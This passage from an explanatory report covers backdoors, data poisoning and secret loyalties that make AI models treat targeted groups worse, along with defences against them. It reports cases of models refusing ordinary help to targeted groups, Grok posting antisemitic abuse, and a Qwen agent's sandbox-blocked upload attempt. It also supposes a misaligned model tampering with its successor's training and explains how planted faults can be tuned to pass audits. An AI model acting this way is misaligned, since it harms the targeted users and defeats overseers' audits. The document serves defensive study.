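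According to the technical appendix to Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?*, refusals left only 1,016 of 3,389 runs to score for vulnerabilities. Spread evenly over five models and 27 customer descriptions, that would be fewer than eight runs per combination. The 5% rise therefore means little, though the 130% rise is harder to dismiss. Booz Allen, a US defence contractor, wants the government to ban Chinese models, but it acknowledges that it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws intentionally.

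Its test of refusals had a better control because it paired requests for tools that US agencies might use against China with requests for equivalent tools directed at Russia. A model that refused because the tools would help the US government should refuse both. Booz Allen reports that the Chinese models accepted the Russian version and refused the Chinese one "in all cases", although its chart shows average refusal rates below 100% for every model. One DeepSeek V4-Pro reasoning trace contains a statement that China had banned Falun Gong, followed by a decision to decline an ordinary request for a web app.

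The strictest test of code security comes from Hirundo, a company that sells modified models. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026) describes how Hirundo had Qwen3-Coder build the same web service many times, changing only the customer. The researchers ran the finished apps and attacked them, rather than relying on an AI judge. Apps for a US defence contractor were 19% more likely to be hackable than apps for a Chinese one, and apps for a Hong Kong democracy group were 28% more likely to leak users' secrets.

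This avoids the weaknesses of an AI judge but covers only one task, with 190 apps for each named customer. At that size, a relative increase of 19% is statistically significant only if more than about half of the Chinese contractor's apps were hackable. The comparison also can't show whether the model did worse work for the Americans or better work for the Chinese contractor. Luria describes the CrowdStrike and Booz Allen results as early evidence of backdoors, a stronger claim than either company made.

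Given these studies, some Chinese models probably serve certain customers worse than others. The evidence is stronger for refusals than for insecure code, and no one has replicated the insecure-code finding on DeepSeek-R1 itself.

### Could it have happened by accident?

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained its model to write insecure code for particular groups. It suggests the cause may be emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave in one narrow way unexpectedly changes its behaviour in other situations. Jan Betley and colleagues, who introduced the term in 2025, fine-tuned language models to write insecure code without warning the user. Some of the models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

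CrowdStrike's proposed explanation doesn't require anyone to have made the code worse on purpose. Chinese rules require public AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", so DeepSeek may have trained its model to follow the party's line. The model could then have learned to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad, and this association could have made all its work on such requests worse, including its code.

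Hirundo's results fit this idea, which CrowdStrike did not test. The company altered Qwen3-Coder's weights to remove its political alignment, and the gaps in code security disappeared as well. That suggests a shared cause, but it doesn't settle whether the gaps were intended, because the same procedure might remove a weakness that someone had planted using the same associations. A better test would give only the political training to a model that treats all customers alike. If the gaps then appeared, we would not need to suppose that anyone had planted them.

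Accident explains the refusals less fully. A developer that must keep its model within China's political rules has an obvious reason to train it to avoid Falun Gong, and the reason given in DeepSeek V4-Pro's refusals was the ban on the group. Someone probably intended the model to avoid the subject, but we lack evidence that anyone meant to deny Falun Gong members ordinary help with a website. An internal document showing that intent would make this the first confirmed case.

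### Grok and Tay

On May 14, 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions, such as how often the HBO streaming service had changed its name and how much a baseball player earned. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports xAI's explanation that someone had bypassed its review process and changed Grok's system prompt to require a particular response on a political topic.

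xAI promised to publish its system prompts, tighten its reviews and have staff watch for problems around the clock. It did not say who had made the change or what had happened to them. It had given a similar explanation in February, when Grok briefly left out sources that accused Musk and President Trump of spreading misinformation. One of xAI's founders blamed an employee for that change.

If xAI's account is right, the May incident shows that one person could deliberately slant a chatbot used by the public. But it doesn't show unequal treatment, because Grok gave the same irrelevant answers to all kinds of users. The change was also discovered quickly, whereas an adversary who had limited the instruction to one group's questions might have gone undetected for much longer.

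Two months later, Grok did post abuse about a particular group, Jews. It praised Hitler, repeated antisemitic stereotypes and drew attention to a user's Jewish surname. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) traces this to a weekend update that told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. xAI deleted that instruction after the posts appeared. It had changed the prompt on purpose, but there is no evidence that it wanted antisemitic posts. Some users had also deliberately provoked such posts.

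Less than 24 hours after Microsoft released its chatbot Tay in 2016, Twitter users had baited it into making racist and antisemitic statements. Microsoft took Tay down and apologised, blaming a coordinated attack by some users.

Tay comes close to meeting all three requirements, since people set out to make it abusive and it then insulted whole groups. But it is unclear whether the cause was internal. Tay would repeat users' words on request, so some of its worst posts were quotations, which aren't evidence that users had changed how Tay would treat anyone else.

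### Two cases from 2026

In the summer of 2026, a developer found hidden code in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. *偷藏3个月，Anthropic删除识别“中国AI”的隐藏代码* (屠, 2026), a report in Chinese, describes how it worked. If a user connected through a proxy, the tool checked whether their computer was in a Chinese time zone and whether the proxy was Chinese or had links to a Chinese AI laboratory. It then recorded the result in the system prompt, through changes to the date and punctuation that a person would hardly notice.

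The code had been there since April, and Anthropic had not mentioned it in its release notes. An Anthropic engineer said it was an experiment to detect unauthorised resale of Claude and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers to copy it). Anthropic then removed the code. *China's coding tools gain as Claude Code is flagged* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's National Vulnerability Database called it a security "back door" that could send users' locations and identifiers to remote servers without consent. Anthropic's policy already barred users based in China.

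In this case, Anthropic has admitted that it deliberately and secretly singled out certain users, but there is no evidence that they received worse answers. The incident is relevant because the marks were in the text that the model reads, where they could have served as a trigger. To give those users worse code, a provider would also have had to train the model to react to the marks, and nobody has shown that Anthropic did.

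The other case involved no target group. In October, the AI company Cohere asked Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a detection rule, but the model instead tried to upload a test string to an Alibaba Cloud address. Cohere's sandbox blocked the upload. Many people suspected a backdoor, so the security company Check Point replayed the moment 64 times for *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026). *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (Wes, 2026) reports that the destinations varied. A backdoor built to send data to one server would probably use the same address each time.

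### Ordinary software has done it

Companies have built software that behaves differently for inspectors. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted installing such software in about 11 million diesel cars. The software recognised an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on, then reduced them on the road. Volkswagen later pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States. The software did not single out a group of people, but the cars passed their tests in the same way that a model with a backdoor can pass a fairness audit.

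In 2017, the New York Times revealed that Uber had used a program called Greyball to single out officials who were trying to catch its drivers operating illegally. The program identified likely officials from clues such as how often they opened the app near government offices. It then showed them cars that did not exist, so that they couldn't get a ride. Uber acknowledged the program and said it would stop using it against regulators.

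Greyball meets all three requirements, but it targeted investigators and relied on rules that people had written. Once someone described those rules to a reporter, their purpose was clear. A neural network's weights contain no such readable rules, so a similar scheme inside a language model would be harder to prove, even with full access to the model.

No official test exposed either deception. Researchers discovered Volkswagen's deception by measuring its cars' exhaust on the road, and people who knew about Greyball told the newspaper.

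### What the lack of a confirmed case means

The table applies the three requirements to each incident.

| Case | Unequal treatment | Internal cause | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1: insecure code | Some evidence, not replicated | Likely, if the gap is real | No evidence |
| Chinese models: refusing Falun Gong | Yes, in some tests | Yes | Censorship likely; denial of ordinary help unproven |
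| Qwen3-Coder: weaker code for US customers | Some evidence | Likely | No evidence |
| Grok, May 2025 | No | Yes, by xAI's account | Deliberate change, but no known target group |
| Grok, July 2025 | Yes, antisemitic abuse | Probably | No evidence |
| Tay | Yes, racist and antisemitic abuse | Only partly | Yes, by users |
| Claude Code | Covert marking, but no evidence of worse answers | Yes | Marking admitted |
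| Qwen upload | No | Unclear | Unproven |
| Volkswagen | No target group | Yes | Yes, to deceive regulators |
| Greyball | Yes | Yes | Yes |

No AI model meets all three. Anyone who alleges planted unfairness has to establish intent, though someone protecting a system may not need to.

How reassuring this is depends on how likely a real case would be to come to light. If n cases exist, and each has an independent probability d of being exposed and proved, then:

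probability of no confirmed cases = (1 − d)^n

If d were 50%, 20 real cases would almost certainly have produced at least one confirmation. If d were 5%, the chance of no confirmations would still be 36%, and getting it below 5% would take 59 real cases.

Nobody knows the value of d, but it is probably low. Someone has to compare the right groups on inputs that contain the trigger, trace the difference to the system, and prove that its makers intended it. If the chances of success at these steps were 30%, 50% and 20%, d would be 3%. A dishonest provider can lower d further. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a provider that knows what an auditor expects can always give answers that look both fair and honest. They also cite criticism that Facebook's recommendation algorithm behaved differently before and during a study by outside scientists, though that difference alone doesn't establish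 its cause.

The known incidents were unusually easy to find. Grok and Tay posted their abuse in public, and Claude Code's hidden check was in software that a developer could reverse-engineer. CrowdStrike acknowledges that the political biases it looked for were fairly easy to anticipate. It would have been much less sure where to look if the target had been the graduates of one university.

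## How does planning for an adversary differ from planning for accidents?

A company that uses a hiring model rarely knows whether anyone has tampered with it, so it has to decide how seriously to take the possibility. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, use "safety" for avoiding unintended harm and "security" for resisting deliberate attacks. They illustrate the difference with a checksum, a short number calculated from a message and sent with it. If noise garbles the message, the number no longer matches, so the recipient knows something went wrong. But someone who alters the message on purpose can calculate a new number to match, so stopping them takes a different tool, such as a code that depends on a secret key.

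A fairness audit has the same weakness if the adversary knows what it measures.

### What a test is worth

Let f be a fault in the model, harm(f) the gap it causes in real use, and gap(f, T) the gap that the auditor measures on test sample T. If nobody chose f with T in mind and T is representative, then for about 95% of samples:

harm(f) ≤ gap(f, T) + 1.64 × standard error

The earlier audit of 10,000 applications had a standard error of about 1.6 points. If it had measured a gap of zero, any accidental fault would probably put the target group at a disadvantage of no more than 2.7 points. A larger sample would lower that limit.

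An adversary who knows T can choose f to suit it. If τ is the largest gap that the auditor accepts, the adversary looks for:

the fault f with the largest harm(f) for which gap(f, T) ≤ τ

The first formula holds only if the fault does not depend on the sample, so it no longer applies when an adversary chooses a fault because the sample misses it.

The first formula works even when accidental faults aren't random. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, points out that software failures are systematic, with a definite cause such as a design mistake. A hiring model that learned from biased labels will repeatedly wrong the same kinds of applicant, but those applicants appear in a representative sample about as often as in real use.

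Suppose a hiring model could have any one of 100 equally likely faults, each of which would do 5 points of harm to the target group, and an audit detects 99 of them. An accidental fault has a 1% chance of being the one the audit misses, so the expected undetected harm is 0.05 points. An adversary who knows the audit will plant the fault it misses, and the full 5 points of harm will go undetected. If the audit detected only 90 of the faults, the expected undetected harm from an accident would rise to 0.5 points, but the harm from the adversary would still be 5 points, because the adversary needs only one fault that the audit misses.

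Publishing the test gives the adversary this advantage. An adversary who had to guess which fault the audit missed would be caught 99% of the time, much like an accidental fault. But an adversary with a private copy of the audit could try the faults one by one, and would need about 50 attempts on average to find the one it missed. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) raises this concern and suggests that AI companies may need to limit who knows the details of their audits.

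A clean audit is also weaker evidence against planted faults than against accidental ones. Suppose that 1% of hiring models contain a planted fault designed to pass the audit, and that 10% of the rest have an accidental fault, which the audit detects 99% of the time. After a clean result, the chance of an accidental fault drops from about 10% to 0.1%. The chance of a planted one rises slightly, from 1% to 1.1%, because the audit has removed models with accidental faults but none with planted ones.

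How much a larger sample helps depends on the attack. The first formula holds no matter who caused the fault, provided the auditor draws a new random sample after the fault is in place and the trigger is as common there as in real applications. In that case, a larger sample makes the fault harder to hide. But it doesn't help if the adversary adds the trigger only after the audit, or if the auditor enforces only the four-fifths rule. An accidental gap could be any size within that rule's limit, whereas an adversary has a reason to make the gap as large as the rule allows.

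A well-meaning developer can create a milder form of the problem by adjusting a model until it passes a test whose cases never change. Most of the remaining faults will be ones that the test misses.

### Goals, access and knowledge

How much harm a test can miss depends on the adversary's goals, access and knowledge. The March 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning classifies attacks by these factors. It leaves out flaws that cause failures without an attacker, such as ordinary inaccuracy.

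The taxonomy lists four attacker goals. An attacker may want to disrupt a service (an availability breakdown), make a model produce outputs that suit the attacker (an integrity violation), or extract private information. With generative models, the attacker may also want to get around the owner's restrictions on harmful uses. Planted unfairness is normally an integrity violation, but a chatbot that refuses one group's questions could also count as an availability breakdown, since that group loses the service.

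For models that classify or predict, NIST distinguishes several kinds of access. The table applies them to the hiring model.

| Access | Who might have it |
|---|---|
| Control of some training data | A contractor who prepares old applications |
| Control of training data but not its labels | A contributor whose records someone else labels |
| Control of the model | The supplier of a checkpoint |
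| Control of source code | An engineer, or the maintainer of an open-source library |
| Control of inputs in use | A recruitment agency that edits candidates' letters |
| Ability to query the model | Anyone who can submit applications and see the decisions |

An attacker's knowledge of a model ranges from black-box to white-box, with gray-box attackers in between, who might know the model's design but not its weights. According to NIST, the main reason to study white-box attacks is to see how a system copes with the worst case, including an attacker who knows its defences. An attacker planting unfairness may benefit more from knowing how the model will be audited than from knowing its weights.

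Planners also have to judge which adversaries are likely. Writing about national security and the most advanced AI systems in *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) think states are the most likely attackers, and that criminals are less likely because theft and ransomware pay better. But for a hiring model, a prejudiced employee or a dishonest supplier is a more obvious suspect than a foreign government.

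They also call systematic political bias the least worrying way to subvert a model, because evaluators can find it by asking repeatedly about sensitive topics. This works when the bias affects every answer on a topic the evaluators think to test. Evaluators are less likely to find a bias against a narrow group, such as the graduates of one university, because they may not think to test for it.

### When the builder is the adversary

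Most earlier research on backdoors treated the model's builder as the victim. Das and colleagues instead treat the builder as the attacker and the model's users as the targets. They consider this scenario increasingly realistic because sites such as Hugging Face let third parties distribute models, and people who download them can see little of how the models were made.

When a model's builder is dishonest, the company loses many of the protections it would otherwise rely on. An outsider has to get poisoned data past the builder's checks, but a dishonest builder runs those checks. The builder also decides what to record about the training data and can test the finished model as often as necessary before anyone else sees it. The company can still examine the model itself, but it should give the builder's assurances little weight.

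Das and colleagues assume that the attacker has four aims:

- The bias should appear reliably when the trigger does.
- The model should otherwise perform well, so that people want to use it.
- The backdoor should survive attempts to remove it.
- If someone does remove it, the model should become much less useful.

The adversary's fourth aim is to ensure that removing the backdoor damages the model, so a company that found it would have to choose between a biased model and a damaged one. Accidental bias can also be hard to repair, but not because someone designed it that way.

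### Two analyses of one hiring model

The table shows how a company might analyse the same hiring model in each way.

| Step | Planning for accidents | Planning for an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which applicants does the model treat worse, and what in the data explains it? | Who might want certain applicants rejected, and what could they change? |
| Base rates | How often have similar models had gaps of this size? | Who has the motive, skill and access, whether or not it has happened before? |
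| Worst case | The largest plausible gap, given the audit results | The most harmful fault that would still pass the audit |
| Data and staff | People make mistakes, so check a random sample of labels | Any one person or supplier may be dishonest, so require a second person to approve changes |
| Secrecy of tests | Publish the cases so that others can repeat the audit | Publish the method, but withhold the cases until after the audit |
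| After a finding | Correct the labels, retrain and test again | Also preserve the logs, find out who made the change, and check everything else they could reach |
| Evidence of safety | Small gaps in a large, representative sample | Also a reliable history of the data and weights, and failed attempts by skilled testers to plant a fault unnoticed |

Planning for accidents relies more on past rates than planning for an adversary does, because adversaries respond to defences. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* bases the likelihood of accidents on historical evidence, and the likelihood of attacks on the adversary's intent, capability and choice of target. For accidents, Khlaaf gives an illustrative probability of between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 for harmful bias in a language model's answers. Nobody has a comparable figure for planted unfairness, and a past rate could mislead anyway.

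The guide uses the term threat shifting for the ways adversaries adapt to defences. They may delay an attack, pick a less protected target, commit more resources or change their method. If the company starts auditing by race and sex, an adversary could target older applicants instead, or wait until the yearly audit is over. If it starts checking its training data, the adversary could tamper with an adapter. An accidental fault does not shift in response to the company's defences.

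Defenders also have to plan for an adversary who acts after the audit. Forethought recommends keeping tamper-proof records of all training data and preventing anyone from swapping the audited model for another. A swap would make the audit results irrelevant to the model in use, and in January 2026 Forethought suspected that even the leading AI companies could not reliably prevent one.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. Other researchers can't check an audit whose cases they never see, and honest developers can't use those cases to find their own mistakes. Publishing the cases after the audit solves part of this, but the auditor then needs new ones for the next audit. If the provider runs the model on its own servers, it sees every case during the audit, so the cases are no longer secret from the provider even if nobody publishes them.

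An adversary is easier to deal with than an accident in some respects. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?*, an online essay, points out that an attacker has to interfere with the training process from outside and may leave traces in logs, data or weights. Penalties can also deter a person, but not a flawed training process. The attacker's task is also more demanding because the attack has to harm the intended group without much effect on others, whereas an accident can harm anybody.

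*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* adds that a planted fault in one company's model probably won't be in another's. The employer could therefore run the same applications through models from several suppliers and look into any disagreements. This would fail if the suppliers had all built on the same poisoned dataset or checkpoint.

The same essay argues that a company that catches an attacker and shuts them out can retrain its model with much more confidence than after accidental misalignment, which may return because its cause is still there. This is persuasive if the company has identified the right person and everything they changed. But if the poison is in a public dataset, retraining on that dataset will bring the unfairness back even after the attacker is gone. The attacker may also have planted several triggers, perhaps with an obvious one as a decoy, so finding one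 is a reason to keep searching.

Testing defences against an adversary requires people who try to beat them. Forethought proposes contests in which one team plants a fault and another looks for it. If the attackers fail, the organisers give them more help, such as more poisoned data, a chance to rehearse against the defenders' tests, or access to the half-trained model. How much help they need to succeed shows how strong an adversary the defences can stop, which an ordinary audit can't show.

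### Secret loyalties

An adversary might also want a model to help someone. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances the interests of a particular actor, the principal, without disclosing this to operators, auditors or users. The principal could be a hostile state or an executive at an AI company.

Such loyalties differ in how broadly they activate and how freely the model acts on them. Suppose that the principal is a recruitment agency that earns a fee for each candidate hired:

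| | Fixed action | Action chosen to fit the situation |
|---|---|---|
| **Active only with a trigger** | The model recommends anyone whose letter contains the agency's password | When the password appears, the model works out how best to help the agency |
| **Active all the time** | The model always ranks the agency's candidates higher | The model checks every task for ways to help, such as nudging a manager to renew the agency's contract |

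The loyalty in the top left is an ordinary backdoor. The one in the bottom right requires a model that can understand the agency's interests, make plans and judge when it is safe to act. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* focuses mainly on broad loyalties, because a widely used model with a broad loyalty could help a small group seize power. Lamerton and Roger (2026) found in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that narrow loyalties have already passed black-box audits, in which the auditor can only question the model and read its answers.

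Planted unfairness differs from a secret loyalty in that it is defined by who is harmed rather than who benefits. The two can overlap, since a model loyal to a politician might give worse help to a rival's supporters. But the agency's favoured candidates could displace people from every group equally, in which case a fairness audit would show no gap between groups. And an employee who plants unfairness out of prejudice may gain nothing from it. That employee's model needs only a harmful response and a rule for recognising the target group.

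*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* estimates that there are about 25 high-priority principals, such as the heads of AI companies and senior government officials, or 500 to 2,000 counting all the technical insiders. An auditor could test a model for loyalty to each of them by name, but there are far too many possible target groups to test for unfairness against each one.

A loyal model may also need to recognise its principal, to learn what they want or follow their instructions. The essay on intentional loyalties suggests that testers could exploit this by impersonating the principal. Testers can't do this with planted unfairness, because the model never needs to hear from the adversary again. The adversary is also harder to identify, because many people might have a grudge against the same group, whereas a loyalty suggests a suspect.

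### Does intent matter to the people harmed?

When a hiring model wrongly rejects an applicant, the applicant loses the job whether the cause was a prejudiced engineer or careless labelling. One could therefore argue that companies should measure outcomes, repair any unfairness they find and ignore motives.

Khlaaf's account of safety supports much of this argument. Khlaaf argues that safety analysis should centre on the harm a system does, including harm it does while working exactly as its makers intended. Khlaaf also says that deliberate threats can be one type of hazard, and suggests that hazard analysis may suit harms from AI better than threat modelling, which aims to protect a system from its surroundings.

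The argument is right that a company should repair the model and reconsider the rejected applicants as soon as it finds a harmful gap, without waiting for proof of intent that may never come. Some legal measures, including the four-fifths rule, also start from outcomes.

But a test can only measure the outcomes in its sample, and intent affects which outcomes those are. In the example with 100 possible faults, the accidental fault and the planted one did the same harm, but the accidental one had a 1% chance of escaping the audit and the planted one was certain to escape. Auditors therefore have to consider intent when they design a test, before they know whether anyone has been harmed. Intent matters again after the repair, because the person who falsified a label might try to put it back into the dataset.

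Few employers could find the harm with outcome tests alone. They would have to record every decision and know which groups each applicant belonged to and who was qualified. But they never learn how the applicants they rejected would have performed, and they have no record of most of the groups an adversary might target. Even with perfect records, the pattern would show only after a trigger had harmed enough people, and someone would still have to look for it among all the possible groups.

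Planning for adversaries also takes money and time, and it can strain relations with staff and suppliers. Accidental bias is common, while no one has confirmed a case of planted unfairness in public use, so a company with a small budget should start with an ordinary audit of the right groups. It can then focus its security work on the people who could change the model without anyone else noticing.

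### When accident and attack mix

Existing bias can hide an attack, because an auditor who finds a gap may blame the original data for all of it. The essay on intentional loyalties similarly argues that if secret loyalties often arise by accident, finding one does little to incriminate anyone unless it seems designed to avoid detection.

An insider can also exploit an accident by leaving it alone. An engineer who discovers that the model underrates a group they dislike could keep quiet, or remove the result from a report. The unfairness would then be partly deliberate, but the model and its data would show no sign of tampering, so the company would have to look at who knew about the problem and what they did.

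People can also mistake an accident for an attack. In 2025, Grok looked up Elon Musk's views before answering some political questions, as a model secretly loyal to him might. The essay suggests that Grok may have picked up the habit by accident, if answers that agreed with Musk tended to score well in training. CrowdStrike also favors an accidental explanation for DeepSeek-R1's insecure code.

A hiring model could accidentally acquire something that looks like a trigger. For example, a job centre might have taught applicants a stock phrase for their letters. If most of those applicants came from one ethnic group and recruiters had usually rejected them, the model might learn to reject that group's letters when they contain the phrase.

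Base rates should make investigators cautious about accusing anyone. Suppose 1 in 100 unfair models is unfair because of an attack, and a suspicious phrase like this appears in 50% of the attacked models but only 5% of the others. The phrase is then ten times as likely in an attacked model, but the chance that this model has been attacked is still only about 9%. That is high enough to justify preserving the logs and checking who supplied the relevant records, but far too low to justify dismissing someone.

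A misaligned model could itself be the attacker. Banerjee and Aarne warn that a model whose goals differ from its developers' might tamper with its successor's training to pass those goals on. They say it would have many opportunities, because AI companies use their models to write code and automate research. The original misalignment would be an accident, but developers have to treat the model as an adversary if it can learn how they test its successor and adapt its tampering to those tests.

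The goals in this scenario may have nothing to do with a particular group, so unfairness might be only a side effect. Inherited bias isn't proof of tampering. Cho and colleagues showed that a student model can pick up a stereotype from a biased teacher model's harmless-looking stories, even without any plan on the teacher's part.

If a model tampered with its successor, dismissing an employee would not remove the cause, and retraining by the same methods might produce another model with similar goals. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* points out that misalignment may affect models from several companies at once, so comparing them might not reveal the problem. The company would have to keep the suspect model away from its successor's data, code and tests.

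## Which defences find or remove planted unfairness?

No defence reliably finds planted unfairness when the defender doesn't know which group it targets. Most existing tools are designed for ordinary backdoors, which affect everyone, and do much worse when a trigger works on only one group. In the most useful check, a tester sends the same request twice, changing only the group, and compares the answers. This doesn't require the model's weights.

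### Recording and limiting the sources

Before training, a company can record who supplied each dataset, adapter and checkpoint, when it arrived and who approved it. It can also store a cryptographic hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. These records let the company notice a swapped file, but they don't show whether a file is poisoned. If a problem turns up later, the company can use them to trace it to a supplier and check everything else that supplier provided.

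A matching hash proves only that the file is the one its uploader published, and the uploader may be the attacker. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead coding agents to run malicious code.

Records of training data also can't expose an attack that involves no training. Zeng, Severi and colleagues, in *Lazare, veni foras*, planted backdoors by editing fewer than ten neurons directly. Comparing the weights with the original model's would reveal a change, but many shared models are modified on purpose, and an attacker could hide a backdoor among the intended changes. Harabor, Ye and colleagues, in *Ghost Hunt*, counted more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face whose names indicate that someone has removed their tendency to refuse requests. Individuals uploaded most of them.

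A company can also limit how much data it takes from any one source. When Xue and colleagues cut the poisoned share of their comment filter's training data from 15% to 1%, the triggered gap halved. But an overall limit does little to protect a small group, because someone who supplies 1% of all records can outnumber the genuine records of a group that makes up 0.5%.

Limiting each contributor's share of the records within each group works better. If no contributor can supply more than 10% of a group's records, an attacker can add at most one false record for every nine genuine ones. But the company can set such a limit only for groups it can identify, and some attacks need very little data. Al Mamun and colleagues used 20 examples to block most questions about one party's healthcare policy.

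### Screening the training data

A poisoned example can look normal to a reader but stand out inside a model. A method called spectral signatures relies on this. The defender trains a model on the suspect data and records its internal representation of each example, which is a long list of numbers, h. Among the examples that share a label, the defender finds the direction v in which these lists vary most, and scores each example:

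score = ((h − average h) · v)²

Poisoned examples that share a trigger tend to lie far out in that direction, so they get high scores. The defender deletes the highest-scoring examples and retrains the model. This method fails if something other than the poison causes most of the variation. Membership of a minority group could do this, and Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues found that defences which delete unusual examples also removed genuine minority examples.

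Luo and Shu tested spectral-signature filtering against their attack on medical image models. At release, the trigger produced the attacker's answer for 63.7% of the target group without filtering and 57.7% with it. These rates match 107 and 97 of 168 women, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After two updates, the rates had risen to 94.8% without filtering and 89.6% with it. Luo and Shu call the rise with filtering a recovery, but the filter seems to have made little difference at any stage. A hospital that downloaded only the checkpoint also wouldn't have the original poisoned data to filter.

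The stories and code that Cho and colleagues used to pass on stereotypes contain no trigger, so they propose a different test for such data. If a teacher model wrote the data under a biased system prompt, the replies should become more likely when another model receives the same prompt. For each reply, the tester calculates:

w = log P(reply, given request and suspected stereotype) − log P(reply, given request alone)

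Any added sentence will change these probabilities somewhat. The tester therefore repeats the calculation with 20 control sentences that have the same structure but a harmless meaning, such as a claim about volcanoes in place of one about Muslims. The dataset fails if z is above 3:

z = (average w for the stereotype − mean of the control averages) ÷ standard deviation of the control averages

| Planted stereotype | Biased datasets flagged | Neutral datasets flagged |
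|---|---|---|
| Religion | 6 of 6 | 0 of 3 |
| Race | 5 of 6 | 0 of 3 |
| Poverty | 3 of 6 | 0 of 3 |
| Gender | 1 of 6 | 0 of 3 |
| Total | 15 of 24 | 0 of 12 |

Cho and colleagues say the test is more sensitive to stereotypes that transmit more strongly. The gender results fit this poorly. Stories carrying the gender stereotype had raised the bias score by 16 to 22 points in all three models, yet the test missed at least two of those three sets of stories. The test raised no false alarms, which is encouraging, but with only 12 neutral datasets the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 22%.

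The tester must also guess the stereotype in advance and use a model from the same family as the one that generated the data. A model from a different family produced false alarms on neutral data. Cho and colleagues therefore present the test as a first screen and warn that an attacker might learn to evade it.

A newer method may let developers identify a hidden trait in poisoned data without first guessing what it is. Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda report doing this in *GhostBusters*, but their test bed included a clean dataset to compare with the poisoned one, and developers would rarely have that comparison.

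### Reconstructing the trigger

A defender who has only the finished model can try to work out the trigger from the model's behaviour. PICCOLO and DBS, two detectors for text classifiers, search for words that change the model's answers when added to ordinary inputs. If they find a short phrase that makes the model call almost every toxic comment harmless, the model probably has a backdoor, because a clean model should have no such phrase.

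Xue and colleagues tested both detectors on comment filters, using 50 clean and 50 backdoored models for each attack.

| Attack | Detector | Backdoored models caught | Clean models wrongly flagged | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group-blind, inserted words | PICCOLO | 49 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 97% |
| Group-blind, inserted words | DBS | 50 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 99% |
| Group-blind, sentence structure | PICCOLO | 45 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 94% |
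| Group-blind, sentence structure | DBS | 46 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 96% |
| BadFair | PICCOLO | 6 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 54% |
| BadFair | DBS | 9 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 58% |

The detectors were nearly useless against BadFair, with accuracy close to the 50% that calling every model clean would have achieved. They failed because they test a possible trigger on a mixture of groups. BadFair's trigger worked on 91.1% of comments about the target group and 21.8% of the others. If one comment in ten concerned the target group, the trigger would change the model's classification of only 29% of the sample, compared with about 98% for a trigger that works regardless of group.

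Xue and colleagues then changed PICCOLO to search within each group separately. This version classified 14 of 20 models correctly (70%). Guessing would do at least as well about 6% of the time, so the improvement is uncertain. The defender also has to include the target group in the search, which is easy if the target is a major religion but hard if it is one university's graduates.

Backdoors triggered by a topic are also difficult to defend against because no fixed phrase sets them off. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct such triggers from a language model's internal workings. They assumed that the defender already knew what the backdoor did and only needed to find what triggered it. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

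### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026, Microsoft announced a scanner that reconstructs triggers in language models without knowing what the backdoor does. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) is the paper behind it. The scanner relies on three signs of a backdoor:

- The model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. This shows up in its attention, the mechanism that controls how much each part of the prompt influences the next word. The answer also becomes much more predictable.
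- The model has memorised some of the poisoned examples. If a tester enters only the special markers that normally structure a chat, the model may reproduce fragments of those examples, including the trigger.
- An incomplete or garbled version of the trigger often works too, so the tester doesn't need to find the exact wording.

The scanner first gets the model to reproduce memorised text. It then picks out suspicious fragments, scores them against these signs and produces a ranked list of possible triggers. It runs the model without training it, which reduces the computing it needs. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights and reports that it was effective, with few false alarms.

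It requires the model's weights, so a customer who can only send prompts to a provider's server can't use it. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and Microsoft says that varied responses, such as insecure code, are harder to trace. Microsoft has not tried it on models that also take images, so we don't know whether it would work against Luo and Shu's attack.

Microsoft's announcement doesn't mention any test on a backdoor that affects only one group. Such a backdoor would probably be harder to find, because the model has to combine the trigger with evidence of the person's group. The attention pattern may be weaker, and a trigger tested on prompts that don't mention the group may appear to do nothing. The memorised examples could still help, since some might name the target group.

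### Comparing a model with its original

A defender who has a trustworthy earlier version of the model can look for what changed. *Watch the Weights* (2025) presents a method for identifying behaviour added during fine-tuning, and it doesn't require the training data. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Their test models included some with backdoors and some trained through subliminal learning, which Cho and colleagues used for stereotypes.

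*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, by Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, describes a detection method that assumes no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. The paper lists censorship of particular topics as one of the hidden behaviours that are hard to detect, so the method is a natural candidate for finding planted refusals.

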